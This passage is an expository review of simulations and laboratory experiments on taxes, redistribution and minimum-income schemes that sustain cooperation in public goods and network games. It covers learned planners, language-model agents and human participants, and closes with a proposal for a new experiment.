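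The quality of a choice behind the veil also depends on how accurately each position is described. Suppose every link requires effort worth 1 a round from each partner, which the scheme ignores. Net of effort, the hub has 8 − 7.2t and each leaf 2 + 1.8t. Fully equalising incomes then leaves the hub with 0.8 and each leaf with 3.8, so the hub becomes the worst off. A maximin planner who counted effort would set the rate at 67 percent, which leaves everyone with 3.2.

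## Trying the scheme on learning agents and on people

A trial can show whether players respond to a scheme as the calculations assume. Software agents are easier to test than people, because a researcher can run thousands of games, change one payment and run them again. Experiments with people give better evidence of how people respond, but most test only one part of a scheme.

### A planner that learned what to pay

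Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, let two software agents play a game 4,000 times. After every game, each agent adjusted its probability of cooperating in the direction that raised its expected payoff. A third agent, the planner, saw both moves and could then pay or fine each player up to 3. The planner also learned, aiming for the highest total income for the two players, less a small charge for using payments. It chose payments by predicting how they would change the players' next adjustment.

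The researchers ran the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the stag hunt. In all three, two cooperators got 3 each and two defectors got 1 each, but the temptation and sucker's payoffs differed. In Chicken, a player gained by exploiting a cooperator but did better to cooperate against a defector. In the stag hunt, each player did best by matching its partner. The table gives the probability that both players cooperated at the end, averaged over ten runs.

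| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation and sucker's payoffs | 4 and 0 | 3.5 and 2 | 2 and 0 |
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Planner that can only move money between players | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| 4,000 games after the planner stops | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner began by rewarding cooperation. Once most players cooperated, it fined defection instead. Because defection was rare by then, the planner's payments shrank towards zero. The bonuses in the model of Schweitzer and colleagues, by contrast, cost most when everyone cooperates.

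The planner did worse when it could only redistribute. In the stag hunt, the average cooperation of 69.2 percent and its spread across runs fit seven runs with almost full cooperation and three with almost none. Baumann and colleagues suggest that redistribution cannot make mutual cooperation more attractive or mutual defection less so, but it doesn't need to. Redistribution was strong enough in principle, because if a defector had to pay slightly more than 1 to a cooperative partner, cooperating would be the better choice in all three games whatever the partner did. In some runs, the planner failed to learn the right payment.

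In the main runs, the planner could compute exactly how the players would learn. When it had to estimate this from observed play, mutual cooperation fell to 61 percent in the prisoner's dilemma and 52 percent in Chicken, and the planner's average payments in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 0.77 to 3.31 a round.

### Switching the payments off

When the researchers switched the planner off, cooperation survived in the stag hunt, where a player gains nothing by defecting against a cooperator. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players went back to defecting. In Chicken, the results varied widely between runs, with both players cooperating about half the time on average.

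These agents did not remember earlier games, so neither could retaliate. When players can retaliate, the choice between permanent punishment and permanent defection is a stag hunt at δ = 0.75, because under the whole-game payoffs calculated earlier each strategy is the best reply to itself. At δ = 0.4 the choice is a prisoner's dilemma again, because a defector who meets a permanent punisher earns 5.67, while two permanent punishers earn 5 each. A designer might therefore be able to withdraw a tax from patient players once they cooperate, but not from impatient ones. This is an inference from the payoffs, and the 2018 study did not test it.

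Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2021) tried a tax with equal rebates in *Data sharing games*. Their two players are a citizen who supplies personal data and a company that buys it. The citizen can cheat by supplying false data, and the company can cheat by not paying for the data or not protecting it. The payoffs are T = 6, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0. A regulator taxes both incomes at up to 50 percent, splits the revenue equally, and learns which rate raises average income. The players adjusted their behaviour after each of 1,000 rounds, and the regulator adjusted the tax every 50 rounds.

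In the pool of two described earlier, a cheat ends up with 6 − 3t and its victim with 3t, where t is the tax rate, so cooperating earns more than defecting against any partner once t exceeds one third. Without a regulator, both players learned to defect and earned 1 each. A regulator that chose between rates of 0, 15, 30 and 50 percent only slowed the collapse of cooperation. One that could choose any rate up to 50 percent kept average income at about 3, out of a possible 5. Both regulators could have set a rate that made cooperation the better choice, so the tax fell short because of how the agents learned. The pair would also average 3 if one player exploited the other in every round.

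The regulator then added a bonus for both players whenever both cooperated, but only for the first 500 rounds. Larger bonuses brought more cooperation, which continued after the bonus ended. When Gallego and colleagues repeated the runs without the tax, cooperation decayed even with high bonuses, so the bonus helped to start cooperation and the tax sustained it.

We have less evidence about withdrawing a scheme from people. In the insurance experiment by Lin and colleagues, participants shared more risk after the formal insurance disappeared. This is some evidence against the worry that people will credit the scheme for their partners' cooperation and stop trusting them when it ends.

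### Sharing on a network when poverty prevents cooperation

Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, come close to testing a guarantee and redistribution on a fixed network. They simulate 50 players with an average of four neighbours each. Every player has a store of resources and shares a pool with its neighbours. A cooperator contributes to its own pool and to each neighbour's. The pools grow by half, up to a cap, and a planner then divides each one among its members. Players tend to copy neighbours who earn more.

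A player can be too poor to cooperate, because cooperating requires a store at least as large as the player's number of links plus one. In the small network, that would be 5 for the hub and 2 for a leaf.

Two simple ways of dividing the pools failed. With equal shares, a contribution of 1 to a pool of five players returns only 0.3 to the contributor, and cooperation fell almost to zero. Dividing in proportion to contributions returns the full 1.5, but defectors get nothing, run out of resources and can never cooperate again. Under this rule, only about half the players ended up cooperating, and the Gini coefficient reached about 0.65.

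The researchers then trained a neural network to divide the pools so as to raise average resources. On scale-free networks, it produced almost full cooperation over 200 rounds, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. Training failed in all eight attempts without guidance, but succeeded in seven of eight when the neural network began by imitating three simple sharing rules. Its results deteriorated on two of the four network types when it was tested on new networks and over 20,000 rounds.

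Oin and colleagues derived a simpler rule from the trained network, and it continued to work on all four. The rule depends on how many links the player at the centre of a pool has and how rich that player's neighbourhood is.

- Around players with few links, the rule often reserves part of the pool for the central player.
- Around players with a moderate number of links, it divides the pool mostly by contribution, with some equal sharing when the neighbourhood is poor.
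- Around hubs, it shares more equally when the neighbourhood is rich.

On scale-free networks, the rule's Gini coefficient was 0.28, about the same as when everyone cooperates and every pool is divided equally.

In these simulations, unlike in the calculations for the hub and its leaves, players can become too poor to cooperate, which is a reason to guarantee a minimum income. However, the rule does not include such a guarantee. The players also copy one another and do not retaliate, so the simulations capture the main benefit of a guarantee but not its drawback, which is that it weakens punishment.

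### Language models as taxpayers and voters

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews research that uses neural networks to design auctions, taxes and other rules. It describes the "AI Economist", a study that trained a planner to set income-tax brackets for simulated people who gathered materials, traded them and built houses. The planner returned the revenue in equal payments, and its objective was to maximise output multiplied by a measure of equality. The simulated taxpayers learned to shift income between tax years to reduce their tax.

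*LLM Economist* (2025) uses language models as both the workers and the planner. Each worker has a written biography, such as that of an entrepreneur who dislikes redistribution or a public servant who is content with moderate rates, and decides how much to work. The planner revises the tax brackets after every simulated tax year. Both studies concern how much people work when taxed, and neither includes a partner whom a player could exploit.

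*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) has language models play a public goods game with managers, elections and punishment, but without a tax. So language models have worked under a learned tax and voted in a contribution game, but in separate studies.

The evidence is mixed on whether language models can stand in for people in such trials. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) reports that they reproduced the results of three laboratory studies of human cooperation, including one on unequal endowments. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, became free riders in public goods games. Newer models may behave differently, so a designer would need to test the models that will take part.

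Some learning agents may not need transfers. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) trained agents against varied partners, and the agents learned to adapt to each one during play. Adapting made them vulnerable to extortion, and the pressure they then put on one another led them to cooperate. A designer should check whether agents will cooperate on their own before taxing them.

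### A 50 percent tax in the laboratory

Cartwright and colleagues ran an experiment in which the money each participant had at the end of a round became their budget for the next. It compared four tax regimes: no tax, a fixed rate of 50 percent, a rate chosen by vote, and a rate drawn at random. The voted and random rates changed every three rounds and could be 0, 10, 25 or 50 percent. Of the 162 groups, 72 began with equal budgets and 90 with unequal ones.

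A 50 percent tax with equal rebates reduces the loss from contributing but does not make contributing profitable. A player who contributes 1 gets back 0.375 without the tax, a loss of 0.625, and the tax reduces that loss to 0.25. According to the formula of Hintze and colleagues, the rate would have to exceed 83 percent for contributing to be profitable within a round, so none of the rates in the experiment was high enough to end the dilemma.

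| | No tax | Voted rate | Random rate | Fixed 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of budget contributed | 42% | 33% | 35% | 44% |
| Average Gini coefficient | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Groups that ended both poorer and more unequal than the median | 40% | 19% | 14% | 0% |

The fixed tax did not raise contributions significantly above the untaxed level. Its effect on wealth depended on whether groups started with equal budgets. With unequal budgets, average wealth over the 15 rounds was 704 tokens with the tax and 412 without it. With equal budgets, it was 365 with the tax and 545 without it. The researchers report the first difference as highly significant and the second as not significant. Their test accounts for repeated observations of the same person but not for four people sharing one project, so it probably overstates the precision. When they compared group averages for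 equal and unequal groups together, the fixed tax made no significant difference to wealth. Wealth also compounds from round to round, so a few very successful groups pull up the averages. The absence of groups that ended both poor and unequal is stronger evidence for the tax.

People's votes on the tax rate can reveal their intentions. Support for 50 percent rose from 17 percent of votes in the first round to 55 percent by round 13. People who voted for 50 percent contributed 46 percent of their budgets, compared with 29 percent for those who voted for no tax and about 22 percent for those who voted for 10 or 25 percent. Contributions varied much less with the rate when the computer drew it at random, which suggests that cooperative people tended to choose the high tax. Participants could also see how many votes each rate had received, and they contributed more when others had voted for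 higher taxes. A vote for a low tax could therefore discourage the rest of the group, which may be one reason why groups that voted contributed less than groups with no tax. In the experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues, by contrast, voting on a fine strengthened cooperation among its supporters.

The experiment tested both the tax rate and the way of choosing it. The computer applied one randomly chosen member's vote, but majority voting would have produced almost the same average rate, 28.0 percent instead of 27.7.

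### A rule trained to win votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used machine learning to find a redistribution rule that people would vote for. In each round, four players could keep their coins or invest them in a common fund, which grew by 60 percent. One player received 10 coins a round, and the other three all received the same amount, from 2 to 10. They trained neural networks to imitate how earlier participants had played, then trained a second system to divide the fund in the way these simulated players would prefer.

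New participants played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use for a final game. Each rule's chance of selection equalled its share of the vote, so nobody gained by voting strategically.

| Rival rule | Share voting for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66% |
| Everyone gets back 1.6 times their own contribution | 61% |
| Shares in proportion to the fraction of endowment contributed | 54.5% |

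The third rival rewards poor players well when they give all they have, but it discourages the rich player from contributing. Suppose the endowments are 10, 2, 2 and 2. If everyone contributes everything, the fund grows to 25.6 and each player gets 6.4. The rich player would keep 10 by contributing nothing. In the experiment, poorer players' contributions grew over time under this rule, but rich players' did not. Rich players' contributions were also lower when the others had less.

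The learned rule also rewarded contributions relative to endowment, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of what they had. It works like a guarantee that players forfeit if they free-ride. The rule did not win in every case. With endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2, it received 47 percent of the votes against the third rival, which is not reliably different from an even split.

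Koster and colleagues also trained a rule on simulated players who maximised their own earnings. When endowments were unequal, this rule paid the three poorer players and neglected the rich one, who soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. Participants preferred the rule trained on human behaviour by 57 percent to 43. They also preferred it, by 62 percent to 38, to the decisions of 61 former participants who had practised dividing the fund and earned £2 for each vote. A scheme tested only on agents that maximise their own earnings might therefore fail with people.

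*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up in which the fund could run out. A planner gave money from the fund to four people, who could keep it or return some, and the returned money grew by 40 percent. The first experiment had 640 participants, with 40 groups under each of four rules. Games lasted up to 40 rounds, and the participants did not know the limit.

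When players received equal shares, the pool usually ran out, and only 5 percent of games ended with all four players still receiving money. When shares were proportional to what each person had returned, 60 percent of games lasted, but none kept all four players active, because anyone who returned nothing got nothing from then on. An even mixture of the two rules kept all four players active in 30 percent of games. Under a learned rule, 65 percent of games lasted, and just over half of those kept all four players active. Total earnings under the learned rule were about 150 percent higher than under proportional shares, and the Gini coefficient was just over 0.2 instead of just under 0.4.

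The learned rule often cut off people who returned little, but only for short periods. It also adjusted its generosity to the amount left in the pool. The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that behaved similarly, and participants liked it better. These results support temporarily denying defectors a guarantee, although the players shared one pool and could not retaliate against a particular partner.

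### Punishment and broken links

Redistribution could weaken cooperation if people punish free riders mainly to narrow income gaps, because the tax would already narrow those gaps. Andersson, Testori and Lo Iacono (2026), in *Inequality aversion and prosocial punishment*, tested this with 320 participants in 80 groups and registered their predictions in advance. Each group played a single public goods round with either equal endowments of 240 units or unequal ones of 43, 146, 251 and 520. Half the groups then had a proportional tax with equal rebates. Finally, participants could punish others by spending one unit for every three they removed.

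Neither the tax nor the inequality significantly changed the total amount of punishment, though the study could have missed a small effect. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the tax did change whom people punished. In unequal groups without a tax, a free rider received about 3.1 more points of punishment for each extra 100 units of income. With the tax, the increase was 0.7 points and not significant. Participants learned about the tax and the punishment only after they had contributed, so the experiment cannot show how either affects contributions. The result is still useful to a designer who relies on retaliation, because it gives no sign that a tax makes people more tolerant of free riders overall.

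The source of inequality may matter more. In *Luck or merit*, Chaudhuri, Claessens and colleagues (2025) let groups with unequal endowments vote for a costly central system that punished free riding. The poorer members would have gained from penalties strong enough to deter free riding, but imposed them only when the inequality was due to luck.

People can also punish partners by leaving them. The experiment by Melamed and colleagues let participants drop one partner and propose a link to another every three rounds, in 40 networks of about 27 people. Inequality in initial wealth increased cooperation, but 15.5 percent of participants lost all their links. This risk was greatest when wealth was unequal and richer partners could produce more for others, even though people in those networks cooperated at high rates. The experiment had no tax or guarantee, but its results suggest that a scheme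 that pays only when a link breaks down would also need a rule for people who have no links left.

### Testing a tax and a floor together

Results from one version of a game may not hold in another. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2026), in *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*, varied 14 features of the game across 360 versions with 7,100 participants. Depending on the version, punishment raised welfare by as much as 43 percent or lowered it by as much as 44 percent. None of the redistribution experiments described above covers nearly as wide a range of versions.

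They also cover different steps of the design.

| Study | Players | Steps tested |
|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | Pairs of learning agents | Setting payments, balancing the budget, withdrawal |
| Gallego and colleagues | Pairs of learning agents | Setting the tax, withdrawing a bonus |
| Oin and colleagues | 50 imitators on fixed networks | Choosing recipients, protecting the poorest |
| Cartwright and colleagues | Groups of four people | Setting the tax, voting on its level |
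| Koster and colleagues, 2022 | Groups of four people | Choosing recipients, voting between rules |
| Koster and colleagues, 2025 | Groups of four people | Choosing recipients, keeping the fund solvent |
| Andersson and colleagues | Groups of four people | Whether a tax changes punishment |

None of these studies tests a minimum income together with a tax on higher incomes on a fixed network where players can retaliate against individual partners. Researchers appear to have rarely tested that combination, with people or with learning agents.

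Such a test could use the small network, with five people playing the hub and its leaves. After each round, a computer would continue the game with a probability of 0.7, so games would last 3.3 rounds on average. Some groups would have no scheme, some a 50 percent tax on total income above 3, some a floor of 2.5, and some both. Given the critical discount factors calculated earlier, full cooperation should be sustainable in every case except the floor alone. The predictions also hold if the leaves have the logarithmic utility used earlier, which gives them a critical discount factor of 0.75 with the floor alone and 0.63 with both.

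The researchers would need outside money, because a general collapse of cooperation would cost them 5.5 a round with both the tax and the floor in place. In the groups with both, they could also test the order of removal. Cooperation should survive if they removed the floor first but become unsustainable if they removed the tax first.
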